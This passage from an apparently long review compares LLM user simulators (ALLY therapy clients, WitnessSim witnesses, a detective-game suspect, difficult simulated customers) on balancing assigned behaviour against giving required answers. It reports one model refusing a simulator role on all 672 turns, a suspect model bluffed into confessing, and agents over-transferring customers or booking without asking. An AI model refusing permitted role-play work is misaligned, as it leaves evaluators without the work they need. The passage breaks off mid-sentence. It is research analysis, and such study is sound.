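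| State | Instruction to the client | Effect on the required answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Engage with what the counsellor asks, at your own pace | The client gives it |
| Micro rupture | "You still answer what is asked, but less fully and less willingly" | The client gives some of it |
| Major rupture | "Do NOT engage with the content of the task or question" | The client withholds it |
| Repairing | Say a little about what hurt, but don't return to the task yet | The client answers only about the rupture |

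Each client also has a fixed way of showing strain, such as shutting down, changing the subject or complaining. This works like an ordinary behaviour label, but the state determines whether and how strongly the client shows it. The prompt also includes the client's general attitude to counselling, which the state overrides where the two conflict.

Before the session, a model lists three or four kinds of counsellor move that might hurt this client. One published client, Marcus, is 39 and likes films but fears being asked to leave the cinema because he is alone. Asking him for details hurts if the counsellor presses him after he hesitates, but it is safe if the counsellor explains why details might help and lets him choose how much to describe.

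After every counsellor turn, a model assigns two scores from 0 to 2. The first, *h*, measures how clearly the turn hurt the client. The second, *r*, measures how openly the counsellor addressed the strain between them. Ordinary program code then updates the state:

- From an intact alliance, *h* = 1 leads to a micro rupture and *h* = 2 to a major one.
- During a micro rupture, any further hurt makes it major. If the turn causes no hurt, a brief check-in (*r* = 1) is enough to restore the alliance, and so is a suitable change of approach.
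- A major rupture moves to repairing only when the counsellor causes no new hurt and addresses the strain explicitly (*r* = 2), or changes the approach while at least partly acknowledging the strain.
- During repair, new hurt brings back the major rupture. The alliance becomes intact again once the counsellor has dealt with the cause and spent at least two turns in this state without hurting the client.

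ALLY also records how the counsellor handled each kind of move. After a partial repair, the code replaces *h* with max(0, *h* − 1) for that kind of move, so a mild repeat no longer counts. After a full repair, *h* is 0 for the rest of the session.

Under ALLY's priority rule for a major rupture, the client should withhold any information, example or rating the counsellor asks for until the counsellor openly addresses what happened. Read literally, the rule covers a date of birth as well as a painful memory. The one exception is that the client may explain what is wrong if the counsellor asks about it directly and sincerely. Repeating the original question doesn't meet that condition, whereas in WitnessSim, a simulator of courtroom witnesses, a direct demand can overcome a witness's resistance.

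A further check compares each draft reply with the client's state and triggers up to two rewrites if they don't match. The assigned behaviour must score at least 3 out of 5 in a micro rupture and 4 in a major one. The system therefore treats a helpful answer during a major rupture as an error to correct.

The published exchange with Marcus shows how natural a withheld answer can look. The counsellor has been asking for specific thoughts, and Marcus says that nothing comes to mind. The counsellor then asks whether he recalls any feeling or bodily sensation from being at home. Marcus replies, "I don't know. It's probably nothing." This fits the question but gives the counsellor no feeling or sensation to explore.

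The counsellor then remarks that Marcus's answers have been getting shorter and asks how that part of the conversation was for him. This time Marcus answers properly, saying he felt pushed to come up with details after he had said the situation was hard to picture. The counsellor admits pressing him, and Marcus asks for more freedom to choose the subject and to be unsure.

Chai and colleagues don't print Marcus's hidden state for this exchange. The counsellor responds with the long repair that ALLY uses only for what looks like a major rupture, so Marcus was probably following the instruction to withhold content. But a man who couldn't remember might have used the same words. So although "I don't know" is a convenient reply for a withdrawn client, it doesn't reliably show whether the model has followed its label.

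Another session, with a daycare worker called Laura, does include the states. Laura forgot to bring a film she had promised the children and now thinks she is the worst instructor there. She wants help with her self-criticism and fears that a helper will try to improve her work instead. The counsellor asks which part of the job she would like to look at, and suggests planning activities or responding when plans change. In a micro rupture, Laura says, "I don't know. Maybe planning activities." The counsellor then asks what good planning would look like. In a major rupture, Laura replies, "I don't know. Never mind. I'm probably just bad at this anyway."

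Both replies show the same assigned behaviour, shutting down, and begin with the same words, but the first picks one of the options and the second gives no answer. The same label produces an answer or a refusal depending on the state. When the counsellor asks how the exercise felt, Laura explains that the conversation had shifted from her self-criticism to doing her job better. By then the alliance is in repair, so she can answer this question, while the one about planning stays unanswered.

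### Realism ratings and the missing comparison

Chai and colleagues generated 228 sessions in which GPT-6 Luna played both client and counsellor. The sessions contained 117 micro ruptures and 59 major ones, so the instruction to withhold an answer applied to only a small part of the data. The counsellor still completed the planned work in 223 sessions. A simulator can apparently refuse some questions without ruining the session, at least when the counsellor knows how to repair a rupture.

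Twenty licensed therapists, 14 with at least three years' experience, rated 20 episodes of rupture and repair, with five therapists rating each episode. The plausibility of the client's reaction to the counsellor averaged 3.72 out of 5, and 63% of these ratings were 4 or 5. The client's responses during the repair averaged 3.58. Agreement between therapists was moderate.

The therapists rated how plausible the client's reaction was as a response to what had just happened, which is fairly close to rating coherence. But a believable refusal and a believable answer could get the same score. The therapists also didn't rate any episodes from real sessions or other simulators, so it is hard to know how good 3.72 is.

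Chai and colleagues' other comparisons reveal less about the client. LLM judges scored the counsellor's skill. A separate analysis compared the emotional associations of the client's words with those in transcripts of 76 real CBT demonstration videos, but word associations can't show whether a client answered a question. ALLY's clients were closer to the transcripts than clients in five other datasets on arousal and dominance, though not on how positive or negative their words were.

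Some evidence suggests that ALLY's states are visible in the dialogue. The counsellor's side includes an observer, a model that reads the conversation without access to the hidden state. It detected 57 of the 59 major ruptures within two counsellor turns and 95 of the 117 micro ones. It initially classified one rupture, Laura's "Maybe planning activities", as normal cooperation. Chai and colleagues caution that these clients probably show strain more clearly than real people do. A major rupture counts as detected even if the observer labels it micro, so the detection rate doesn't establish that the client withheld the answer.

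Qin and colleagues' ratings of CARS come closer to separating the two sides of the conflict. Four CBT experts assessed 120 dialogues, with four models playing the client. The "resistance fidelity" score measures whether a reply shows the intended type of resistance, or label adherence. The "resistance rationality" score measures whether resistance and its strength were appropriate at that point. A client who resists when the context calls for cooperation loses marks for rationality, even if the resistance is convincing.

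| Model playing the client | Fidelity | Rationality |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 4.05 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.81 | 3.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.37 | 3.70 |

GPT-5.4 was better at showing resistance than at judging when to show it, and Gemini was the reverse. MiniMax scored highest on both, so doing better at one doesn't require doing worse at the other. The test covered only four models and had no simpler client prompt for comparison, so we can't tell from the scores how much CARS's reasoning steps contributed. Rationality also measures the timing and strength of resistance, not whether the client answers the question, so the researcher who objects to numbers and then describes the problem could get the same two scores as one who objects and stops there.

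None of these evaluations directly measures how often the behaviour displaces a required answer, but ALLY produces most of the data needed to do so. Its observer notes whether each client reply contains usable content, partial content or none, and the program separately records the hidden state. Comparing the two would show how often clients in a major rupture withheld the answer and how often those in a micro rupture still gave one. Chai and colleagues use the notes on content to help the observer judge ruptures, but they don't report this comparison.

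## WitnessSim: evasive and hostile witnesses asked for a direct answer

In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report something close to the comparison missing for ALLY. Their system, WitnessSim, plays a witness at a deposition, where a lawyer questions someone under oath before trial. In the main tests, they scored the answer and the assigned behaviour separately, so a witness could get credit both for answering properly and for staying hostile.

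Depositions suit this problem because the lawyer is entitled to an answer. In US federal civil cases, an evasive answer counts as a failure to answer, according to a summary of the rules from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The lawyer can ask the court to order a proper answer, but doing so for every vague reply isn't practical, so a trainee needs to practise on a witness who evades broad questions but answers precise ones.

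### How a question changes the witness

WitnessSim describes a witness's current state with six numbers between 0 and 1: composure, knowledge (how well the witness recalls the facts), agreeableness, verbosity, rigidity (how firmly the witness sticks to an account) and performance (how polished and well prepared the witness is). Each of ten witness types has its own baseline. Agreeableness, for example, starts at 0.90 for a cooperative witness and 0.15 for a combative one. Every question changes the numbers, and they gradually return towards the baseline when the pressure eases.

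Ordinary program code first gives the question a pressure score, *p*, by looking for set phrases:

*p* = 0.1 + 0.2 × (high-pressure phrases) + 0.1 × (medium-pressure phrases), up to a maximum of 1

High-pressure phrases include "isn't it true", "you knew" and "admit", while "who authorized" is a medium-pressure phrase. For example, the invented question "Isn't it true you knew about suspicious orders in March? Admit that." contains three high-pressure phrases, so *p* = 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7.

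The code then scores the sensitivity of the topic, *s*. Each witness has a list of sensitive topics, with weights from 0 to 1. The code counts the words that the question shares with a topic and divides by the number of different words in both combined. If the topic is "suspicious orders", the overlap is 2 words out of 12, or 0.17. This is above the cut-off of 0.15, so the code multiplies it by the topic's weight. With a weight of 0.9, *s* = 0.15. The method is crude, because two more words in the question would reduce the overlap to 2 in 14, below the cut-off, and *s* would drop to zero.

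A third formula combines these scores with the form of the question:

stress = 0.5*p* + 0.3*s* + 0.2 if the question is leading

A leading question suggests its own answer. If the code classifies this one as leading, the stress is 0.35 + 0.045 + 0.2 = 0.595.

Each of the six numbers has its own update formula. Composure changes by −0.25 × stress × composure, plus 0.08 × (baseline − composure). At a stress of 0.595, a cooperative witness at the baseline of 0.80 therefore loses 0.25 × 0.595 × 0.80, or about 0.12. The table shows the change in all six numbers, calculated from the published formulas and assuming this is the first question of the deposition.

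| | Cooperative witness | Combative witness |
|---|---|---|
| Composure | 0.80 → 0.68 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Knowledge | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.15 → 0.19 |
| Verbosity | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.61 |
| Rigidity | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.85 → 0.86 |
| Performance | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.50 → 0.50 |

The combative witness becomes slightly more agreeable because pressure pulls agreeableness towards 0.5, whether it starts above or below that. Performance hardly changes because its formula includes fatigue, which builds up over the first 20 questions.

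When the numbers pass certain thresholds, the code adds a note to the language model's instructions, such as "witness combative" if agreeableness is below 0.28 and rigidity is above 0.60. The model, which was Claude Sonnet 5 in the main tests, then writes the reply from the witness's background, the six numbers, any notes and the conversation so far. WitnessSim has no formula or explicit priority rule for whether the witness answers, so the model has to judge from the numbers and the question how directly the witness should answer.

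Bitan, Nahari and colleagues (2016) wrote that decision into the code of an older system for training police officers, described in *Psychologically based Virtual-Suspect for Interrogative Interview Training*. Their simulated suspect's state also changed with every question, and "hot" topics had separate effects. Each question had prewritten truthful, deceptive and neutral replies, and the suspect's state set the odds of each kind, so the probabilities served as a priority rule. A guilty suspect in a stable state always lied about the crime. In the worst state, the chance of a lie fell to 10%, against 50% for the truth and 40% for a neutral reply such as "I do not recall". Twenty-four people who read transcripts judged the suspect's replies about as likely to be a person's choice as replies that a human instructor had chosen, while random replies seemed much more like a computer's choice.

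### Five questions for an evasive witness

To test WitnessSim, Vetticaden and colleagues took 300 transcripts from US litigation over prescription opioids and built a simulated witness from each. Every witness first answered up to ten of the real lawyer's early questions, excluding any that would have revealed the topic of the test.

The evasive witness then faced five increasingly narrow questions. The first was a request to describe a company's involvement in some activity, the second was about who was responsible for decisions about it, and the third was about a department's responsibility. The fourth and fifth each stated a specific proposition and ended with "correct?" An invented example of the fifth is "Your department approved those orders, correct?"

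Claude Sonnet 5 was also the LLM judge. It labelled each reply for hedging, quibbling and similar behaviour, and classified the final reply as yes, no, partial, or a continued challenge to the question. To pass, a witness had to hedge, quibble or fail to respond at least once in the first four replies, then give a yes, no or partial answer to the fifth question. A witness who was direct throughout would therefore fail, as would one who never answered.

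Of the 300 witnesses, 298 (99.3%) were evasive early on and 281 (93.7%) gave a substantive final answer. The 279 witnesses that did both passed, a rate of 93.0%. The judge found resistance in 97.0% of replies to the broad opening question and 97.3% of replies to the first attempt to narrow it, but in only 37.3% of replies to the final demand.

Of the 281 witnesses who eventually answered, 93 (33.1%) still hedged, qualified or quibbled. Such a witness might reply to the invented question above, "Yes, although 'approved' is a strong word for what we did." The judge found no remaining evasion in the answers of the other 188.

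The 99.3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because one hedge in four replies was enough to count. In a separate test, the judge found hedging in 96.3% of cooperative witnesses' replies to open questions. Vetticaden and colleagues didn't put the five narrowing questions to a cooperative witness, so we can't tell how much of the early evasion came from the "evasive" label and how much from the way the model answers broad questions about opioid litigation.

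The six numbers also probably didn't cause the change at the end. "Correct?" isn't on the list of pressure phrases, and in another test the researchers class a question ending that way as closed, not leading. Unless the final proposition contained a listed phrase, its pressure score would be 0.1, the minimum. More likely, the language model recognised a narrow question and answered it.

### A hostile witness asked about one fact at a time

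The hostile test used the combative witness type. The lawyer began with three accusations, such as "You chose not to escalate concerns" about a topic, ending with "correct?" In the fourth question, the lawyer said they would take things one fact at a time and asked whether the witness had had access to certain information. In the fifth, the lawyer asked whether that information had pointed to a real concern.

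In WitnessSim, the judge could give one reply several labels. "Yes, I had the reports, and you've had them for two years, so why are you asking?" would count as both a controlled answer and pushback. If the judge had been forced to choose between "answered" and "resisted", a reply like this would have counted as a failure either to resist or to answer.

All 300 witnesses resisted the accusations. When asked the last two questions, 293 (97.7%) gave a controlled answer, and 285 of those 293 (97.3%) still showed hostility or resistance.

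| | Evasive witness | Hostile witness |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the behaviour early on | 99.3% | 100% |
| Gave a substantive answer at the end | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Of those who answered, still showed the behaviour | 33.1% | 97.3% |

Both witnesses nearly always answered, but the hostile witness usually stayed hostile while answering, whereas the evasive one usually stopped being evasive. One explanation is that "hostile" here describes how a witness speaks, while "evasive" describes what the witness says. A witness can confirm a fact angrily, but confirming it leaves little to evade. Vetticaden and colleagues don't propose this interpretation, and they didn't design the tests to check it.

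Differences between the tests could explain part of the gap. The hostile witness had just heard three accusations, which gave it good reason to stay hostile. The judge also checked for remaining hostility across the last two replies but for evasion only in the last one. Resistance fell to 54.7% on the first one-fact question and returned to 96.0% on the second, so some witnesses may have answered calmly and then turned hostile again in the next reply.

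Hostile characters don't always answer the question, either. *DeEscalWild* (2026) includes a prompt for simulating an aggressive suspect in a police encounter, with sample replies for the model to imitate. When asked about weapons, the suspect shouts "No!", which is hostile but still answers the question. When asked for a driving licence, he says he did nothing wrong and refuses to show the officer anything. These examples give the model no rule for when a hostile suspect should refuse.

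A third of the evasive witnesses answered but still hedged, as people do in real courtrooms. Galatolo and Drew (2006), in *Narrative expansions as defensive practices in courtroom testimony*, studied witnesses who defended themselves by saying more than the yes or no the lawyer had asked for. Chen et al. (2025), in *The defendant's dilemma*, found that defendants in Chinese courts try to cooperate and defend themselves at the same time, for example by denying only part of an accusation or explaining why they don't know something.

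### What counts as an answer, and who counts as evasive

These tests count an answer as substantive whether or not it is true. In the evasive test, 215 of the 300 final replies (71.7%) were "yes", 57 were partial answers, 19 were challenges to the question and only 9 were "no". Many of the "yes" replies may be correct, since the researchers built the questions from case material. But if a model agreed with any firm statement, its answers would also count as substantive. A trainee who practised on such a model could wrongly conclude that insistence produces the truth.

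The evasive witness is poorly defined. Vetticaden and colleagues began with 14 candidate types and kept the ten that differed enough from one another. "Evasive" is not among the ten and has no published baseline, although three of the tests use it. WitnessSim calculates an evasion score, but the score doesn't distinguish a witness who can't answer from one who won't. Half its weight goes to lack of knowledge, and the rest to speaking very little or a great deal and to being well prepared. By that formula, a talkative witness who knows the facts has a baseline score of 0.53, and a combative witness has one of 0.48.

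### Trivial, repeated and accusing questions

A realistic evasive witness should still confirm his own name. To check this, Vetticaden and colleagues asked each evasive witness three trivial questions, such as whether they were in a deposition, and three about sensitive parts of the case. They asked each question in a separate, identical copy of the conversation, so earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. The judge scored evasion from 0 (fully direct) to 2 (substantially evasive).

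Evasion averaged 1.02 on sensitive questions and 0.45 on trivial ones. It was higher on the sensitive questions for 86.0% of witnesses, lower for 5.3% and equal for the rest. PatientAct gets this kind of selectiveness by blocking particular memories, but here the model produces it without a rule. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since one of the sensitive questions was open and another began "Isn't it true", while all the trivial ones asked for a yes or no. The trivial average also isn't especially low for questions like "Do you understand the question I just asked you?"

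The form of a question clearly affected the length of the reply, which the researchers could measure without a judge. Cooperative witnesses averaged 176 words for an open question, 87 for a closed one and 68 for a high-pressure one. In a separate narrowing test, the judge found that 59.3% of talkative witnesses rambled at first and later became focused, while 40.3% stayed on the subject throughout, however long their replies. By the final demand, 79.7% of talkative witnesses gave a direct answer.

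Another test repeated the same question five times in a row. Every combative witness acknowledged the repetition or showed irritation by the second time the question was asked, compared with 88.3% of evasive witnesses and 71.3% of cooperative ones. The witnesses almost always kept to the substance of their earlier answers, and none of the 900 sequences contained two nearly identical replies. This is useful for a simulator because growing irritation can show the witness's assigned behaviour without changing the substance of the answer.

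The researchers ran two tests of whether cooperative witnesses would agree to whatever the lawyer said. In the first, the lawyer asked whether the witness would personally admit to having "dropped the ball" over some damaging fact, and 297 of 300 avoided a full admission without turning hostile. In the second, a chain of five increasingly accusing statements, no witness accepted all five. But 27.3% objected to the first statement, which was earlier than the researchers wanted from a cooperative person.

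### Human checks on the scores

One model created the witnesses, wrote their replies and judged them, and the judge's instructions named the test. To check the judge, members of the research team scored samples of the replies without seeing its scores. In 48 cases of the evasive witness's final reply, they agreed with the judge 91.7% of the time on whether the witness had answered and 89.6% of the time on whether evasion remained. For the hostile witness, the figures were 95.7% and 93.6% of 47 cases.

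Vetticaden and colleagues also adjusted these figures for chance agreement. With two possible verdicts, the adjustment assumes guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 91.7% becomes (0.917 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.83. They treat 0.70 or more as strong, and all four measures reach that level. They report no human check of the early-evasion figure.

Agreement was weaker on finer distinctions. It was 87.8% for evasion on the trivial questions and 78.1% on the sensitive ones. It was only 48.4% for the tone of cooperative witnesses, on a three-point scale, and the researchers don't rely on that measure.

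To judge whether the testimony sounds real, three lawyers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing which came from the real transcript and which from WitnessSim. Both excerpts in a pair gave a witness's answers to the same four questions. The lawyers chose the more plausible excerpt, or said that both or neither were plausible.

| Lawyer | Preferred WitnessSim | Preferred the real witness | Tie | Neither |
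|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associate | 30.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| Senior litigator | 32.7% | 28.6% | 22.4% | 16.3% |
| Senior arbitration counsel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The arbitration counsel had an engineering background and had worked on legal simulations, so probably knew the habits of machine-written text. The senior litigator saw a later set of excerpts with revised WitnessSim answers, so the results in the table's first two rows didn't come from the same test. With only one lawyer in each role, the safest reading is that WitnessSim can pass for a real witness over four answers, unless the reader knows what to look for.

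The differences are easier to measure over a whole deposition. Vetticaden and colleagues used another model's internal activity to trace 23 emotions through 55 real transcripts and 100 simulated ones written by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The rises and falls matched slightly better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.15, but the simulated witnesses varied much less. The method is exploratory, and the researchers haven't checked it against human ratings of the witnesses.

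### A suspect who confesses to invented evidence

WitnessSim's accusing questions drew on facts from real cases, so the tests don't show what a witness would do if the lawyer made something up. Rahmati and Zhao (2026), in *Enforcing Narrative Reliability and Epistemic Pacing in LLM-Driven Detective Games*, saw this happen in a game where the player interrogates a kidnapping suspect, Adrian Gale, by typing questions. Gale is supposed to lie and deflect until the player has worked through the case.

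In the simpler version of the game, one language model played Gale from a long prompt. One player asked Gale whether he knew that a man called Abel had a GPS tracker, and said the police could follow it. The player had made up the tracker, but Gale panicked, and after one more push he confessed to the kidnapping and admitted that he had invented Abel. Another player announced that Gale's lawyer had arrived, spoke as the lawyer and advised Gale to confess, which he did.

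Ten of 33 players got a full confession from this version, after an average of 33.6 turns. In WitnessSim's terms, Gale gave way and answered substantively. But the player hadn't found a contradiction or produced real evidence, so by answering, the model failed to play its role. The game used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, and newer models may be harder to bluff.

To prevent these confessions, Rahmati and Zhao built what they call a structured knowledge tree. Each node in the tree is one fact or lie from the written story. It records whether the player has uncovered it yet, whether it is true, which other nodes it contradicts, and which nodes become available after it. Three copies of the model then handle each question:

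1. The first looks at the nodes that the player could uncover next and picks the one that best matches the question, or none if nothing fits.
2. The second writes Gale's reply, using the chosen node.
3. The third checks whether the reply clearly conveyed the fact. If it did, the program marks the node as uncovered and opens up the ones below it.

When the player spots two contradictory nodes, such as an alibi at home and a night shift, they select both on a board. Gale then concedes the point in a prewritten scene, and the game moves to a new phase with a new tree. The confession comes only after the fourth phase, however hard the player presses, so the story's order takes priority over the player's question.

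None of the 33 players got a confession from this version. This was almost guaranteed, since sessions lasted 20 minutes and nobody found more than three contradictions. Still, 24 players made some progress by finding at least one.

The tree made Gale more reliable, but he still believed some of the players' bluffs. Replies with a serious invention or inconsistency fell from 17.8% to 6.3%. Among these, the number in which Gale accepted a player's false claim rose from about two (1.3% of 152 errors) to seven (14.3% of 49). One player typed that she was Rachel, the kidnapped woman, and Gale replied, "You're... you're standing right in front of me." Accepting a false claim couldn't lead him to the confession, however.

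A secret is safer when it is left out of the model's input than when the model is told to keep it, as PatientAct's blocked memories also suggest. The clearest evidence comes from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), which gave models scenes containing a fact that their character couldn't have heard, seen, read or understood. Across 11 open-weight models, the fact appeared in replies about 61 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. When the input contained only what the character could observe, that figure fell to zero. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked the fact in the main test even when it was in their input. Gale's position is a little different because he knows what he did and has to hide it.

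The tree created a new conflict between the chosen fact and the player's question. Once the first model has picked a node, the second must reveal its fact in that reply, even if the fact is only loosely related to the question. Gale might bring up the tunnels the victim escaped through and act as if the detective had mentioned them first. Players complained about these unprompted revelations more than any other broken behaviour. Rahmati and Zhao suggest letting Gale hold back an available fact until the player insists on it, which would make him more like WitnessSim's evasive witness.

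## Difficult simulated customers who must still supply the facts

Developers often test tool agents, which are language models that can search and change a company's records, on simulated customers. If the task is to reserve a train seat, they check afterwards whether the right booking is in the database. The customer therefore has to mention the date of travel, whereas a suspect in a detective game can keep a secret for the whole session. If the customer is so busy complaining that they never say "Sunday", even a perfect agent can't book the right train, and the developer learns nothing about the agent from its failure.

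Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, describe an extreme case from a test in which an agent tries to change a simulated person's mind. Claude Opus 5 was supposed to play that person, but it declined the role and returned no text on all 672 recorded turns. The test software replaced each missing reply with a stock sentence and assigned a reward of zero, so every agent scored zero. Phan and colleagues count these zeros as failures of the simulator.

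A simulated therapy client can give a counsellor useful practice even when it withholds an answer, as ALLY's clients do after a major rupture. A simulated customer can be just as unpleasant, but it must eventually supply the facts.

### Four behaviours built on a cooperative customer

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025, revised 2026), Shim, Song and colleagues designed a simulator around this requirement, which they call goal alignment. By the end of the conversation, the customer must have conveyed every request and fact in their goal. Goal alignment takes priority over the assigned behaviour across the whole conversation, but the behaviour can displace a required answer on one turn if the customer gives it later.

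The simulator starts as a cooperative customer played by GPT-4.1-mini, which writes one message at a time based on the goal and the conversation so far. The program also splits the goal into separate facts. In one published goal, the customer wants a table for two at a Cambridge restaurant at 18:45 on Sunday and a train that arrives by 09:15 the same day. With details such as the type of food and the departure station, this goal contains 11 facts.

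After each message, a tracker (another call to a language model) picks out the facts the customer has just stated. If the customer tries to end the conversation with some facts still unstated, the program adds those facts to the message in a new sentence.

A separate check stops the customer from leaving too early. In one example, the agent asks the customer to confirm a flight, and the customer says "Yes, please go ahead" and ends the conversation. The agent would then have no chance to make the booking, so the program removes the ending. The check lets customers leave if they are only thanking the agent or are walking out in anger, though an angry customer must first supply every fact.

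Shim and colleagues then add one of four behaviours:

| Behaviour | How the program produces it | What happens to the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for unavailable services | A model adds three requests that the agent's software can't meet, such as a private dining room | The original facts stay in the goal |
| Going off on tangents | A model writes an unrelated remark to suit a random persona, and merges it with the cooperative message | The merged message must keep them, but a complaint about an ignored remark can replace a message |
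| Impatience | After a failure or delay, a model writes an insult, a threat or a demand to hurry | An outburst can take up a whole turn |
| Incomplete messages | A model shortens the message to a few words, or the program cuts it off at a random point | The short version keeps them, and the tracker marks any that were cut off as unsent |

Each new failure or delay makes an outburst from an impatient customer more likely, though a delay counts only once the customer has given all the facts. After the first outburst, a model rewrites the customer's ordinary messages in a cynical tone but must keep their factual content. The label "impatient" therefore describes how the customer speaks. One customer eventually gives the restaurant, day, time and party size, and adds, "Let's hope this goes smoothly."

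The customer takes a while to give the required answer, though. The agent had offered a table at the same restaurant much earlier, and the customer replied with five angry messages in a row, including a threat of legal action. The prompt for an outburst tells the model to express frustration "regardless of the context of this conversation", so the reply doesn't have to address the agent's question. This makes the conversation less coherent on those turns.

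Tangents can also delay an answer. One simulated customer asks for a hotel and, in the same message, for the highest score in golf history. The agent replies that it has no access to golf scores. When it later asks whether to go ahead with the booking, the customer only complains that nobody cared about the golf question, and the agent has to ask again before the customer confirms. The complaint was unfair, so some of the difficulty in these tests comes from the simulator's own mistakes.

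### A message that breaks off

The cut-off messages show most clearly how the tracker keeps facts from being lost. In an invented example based on the restaurant goal, the cooperative customer writes, "Could you book a table for 2 people at 18:45 on Sunday?" The program cuts the message off, so the agent receives only "Could you book a table for 2 people at". The tracker records the number of people as conveyed and the time and day as unsent.

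If the agent asks for the time, the customer can reply "18:45", which leaves the day as the only fact not yet given. A careless agent might then assume the customer means today and make the booking without asking. When the customer tries to say goodbye, the program adds a sentence such as "It needs to be on Sunday", so the agent can correct its mistake. If it doesn't, the developer can reasonably blame the agent.

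A real conversation from the tests followed the same pattern. A customer who wanted to swap an air purifier sent "Exchange to large r". The agent listed two models for large rooms and asked which one the customer wanted, and the customer named one in the next message. A less careful agent told a party of seven that the restaurant took bookings for at most six, and the customer replied "Split group into". The agent booked a table for six without waiting to hear how the customer wanted to split the group.

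### How the agents coped

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 89 scenarios from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and restaurants in Cambridge, and 157 from τ-bench, which covers airline and retail customer service. Each MultiWOZ scenario required several kinds of booking. Each agent tried every scenario four times and succeeded only if the final database exactly matched the correct one. The table shows the success rate averaged across the five agents.

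| Customer | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 61.0% | 29.7% |
| Asks for unavailable services | 54.1% | 26.7% |
| Goes off on tangents | 46.6% | 22.7% |
| Impatient | 55.1% | 26.8% |
| Sends incomplete messages | 49.5% | 27.8% |

Tangents lowered scores the most on both. These are averages, though, and the agents differed widely. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the five, fell only from 92.7% to between 88.2% and 90.7% on MultiWOZ, depending on the behaviour. All five agents are old, but *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (2026) also found average drops of 4% to 20% on τ-bench when frontier models faced simulated customers with difficult traits.

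The agents failed for different reasons depending on how the customer behaved. They more often invented settings that the booking software didn't have when customers sent incomplete messages. With impatient customers, they apologised far more, which used up time and could set off another outburst. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 87 impatient customers to a human, compared with 17 cooperative ones. Shim and colleagues removed the transfer option from the main tests because agents used it too freely.

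Training on conversations with difficult customers made a small model better at handling them. When trained only on conversations with cooperative customers, the model succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. When 60% of the training conversations involved difficult customers, the 61.2% success rate rose to 85.7%, and success with cooperative customers didn't fall.

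### Conversations that failed the check

After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini checked whether the customer had conveyed every fact. If not, Shim and colleagues discarded the conversation and reran it until the customer did. The success rates above therefore exclude any conversation in which the behaviour kept the customer from ever conveying a fact. This keeps the test fair to the agents, but the rates don't measure how often the simulator's priority rule failed.

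A separate count suggests it seldom did. Of 1,230 conversations with cooperative customers and with customers assigned each of the four behaviours, only 37 (3.0%) failed the check at the first attempt. In 18 of these, the customer had stated the fact but the checker missed it, for example when the customer said "Wi-Fi" and the goal used the word "internet". In another ten, stating the fact would have sounded odd, such as naming a backup flight when the first choice was available. In the remaining nine, a background detail like "I'm getting into gaming" never came up. Shim and colleagues don't attribute any of the failures to the assigned behaviours.

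The check doesn't record when the customer supplies a fact. In one published τ-bench conversation, a customer argues at length about a refund and is refused every time. Near the end, she demands that the agent alert its managers and adds her user ID "for your reference", though the agent never asked for it. The program probably inserted the ID as the last missing fact. The check counts it as delivered, even though it came too late to be useful.

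An agent could also fail because a late fact left it too few steps to finish. Each agent had only 30, counting both its replies and its uses of the booking software. On MultiWOZ, the weakest agent, GPT-4.1-nano, ran out of steps in 15% of conversations with cooperative customers and 44% with customers who went off on tangents. When Shim and colleagues raised the limit to 50, its success rate with those customers was still only 12.6%, against 22.5% with cooperative ones, so the step limit wasn't the main cause of the gap.

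### Is a prompt enough?

Shim and colleagues also built a simpler customer whose prompt just described the behaviour, with no tracker, ending check or separate step for adding the behaviour. They compared the two simulators on customers with two behaviours at once, using GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. These are the MultiWOZ results:

| Behaviours | Agent success, prompt only | Agent success, full simulator | All facts at first attempt, prompt only | All facts at first attempt, full simulator |
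|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, unavailable services | 84.6% | 82.3% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| Tangents, incomplete messages | 87.6% | 76.1% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| Tangents, unavailable services | 84.6% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 94.9% |
| Impatient, tangents | 90.2% | 82.9% | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Incomplete messages, unavailable services | 90.4% | 78.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Incomplete messages, impatient | 92.4% | 80.1% | 97.5% | 96.3% |

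The full simulator, which included the tracker, and the simple prompt were about equally good at conveying all the facts, at roughly 95% on average. But the full simulator was usually harder for the agent, especially when its messages were incomplete. A model given only a description of bad behaviour may deliver the facts reliably because it doesn't behave very badly. The full simulator showed more of the behaviour and still delivered about as many facts, though Shim and colleagues didn't test how much of this was due to the tracker by removing it.

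A more difficult customer isn't necessarily more realistic. Nine people judged which customer's behaviour seemed more human in pairs of conversations. They chose the full simulator about 70% of the time. They compared the two simulators only with each other, not with real customers, and nobody asked them whether a real customer would have supplied every fact.

### MIMESIS: rewarding the right moment

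Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a model to behave like a difficult customer instead of using extra program steps to produce the behaviour. They identified 13 behaviours in 2,155 conversations in which people recorded their thoughts while talking to an AI assistant. The most common, with 285 instances, was judging an answer by a standard the person had never mentioned. Others include adding new requirements once the assistant has made progress, contradicting oneself, and not answering a request for clarification.

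The simulator, MIMESIS, practised these behaviours in customer-support scenarios by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns from a score for each attempt. In a third of the scenarios it had no difficult behaviour to show. In the others, a judge gave each conversation four scores: *e* for showing the behaviour, *p* for placing it at a suitable moment, *n* for naturalness, and *c* for consistency with the facts and rules of the scenario. The reward combines them:

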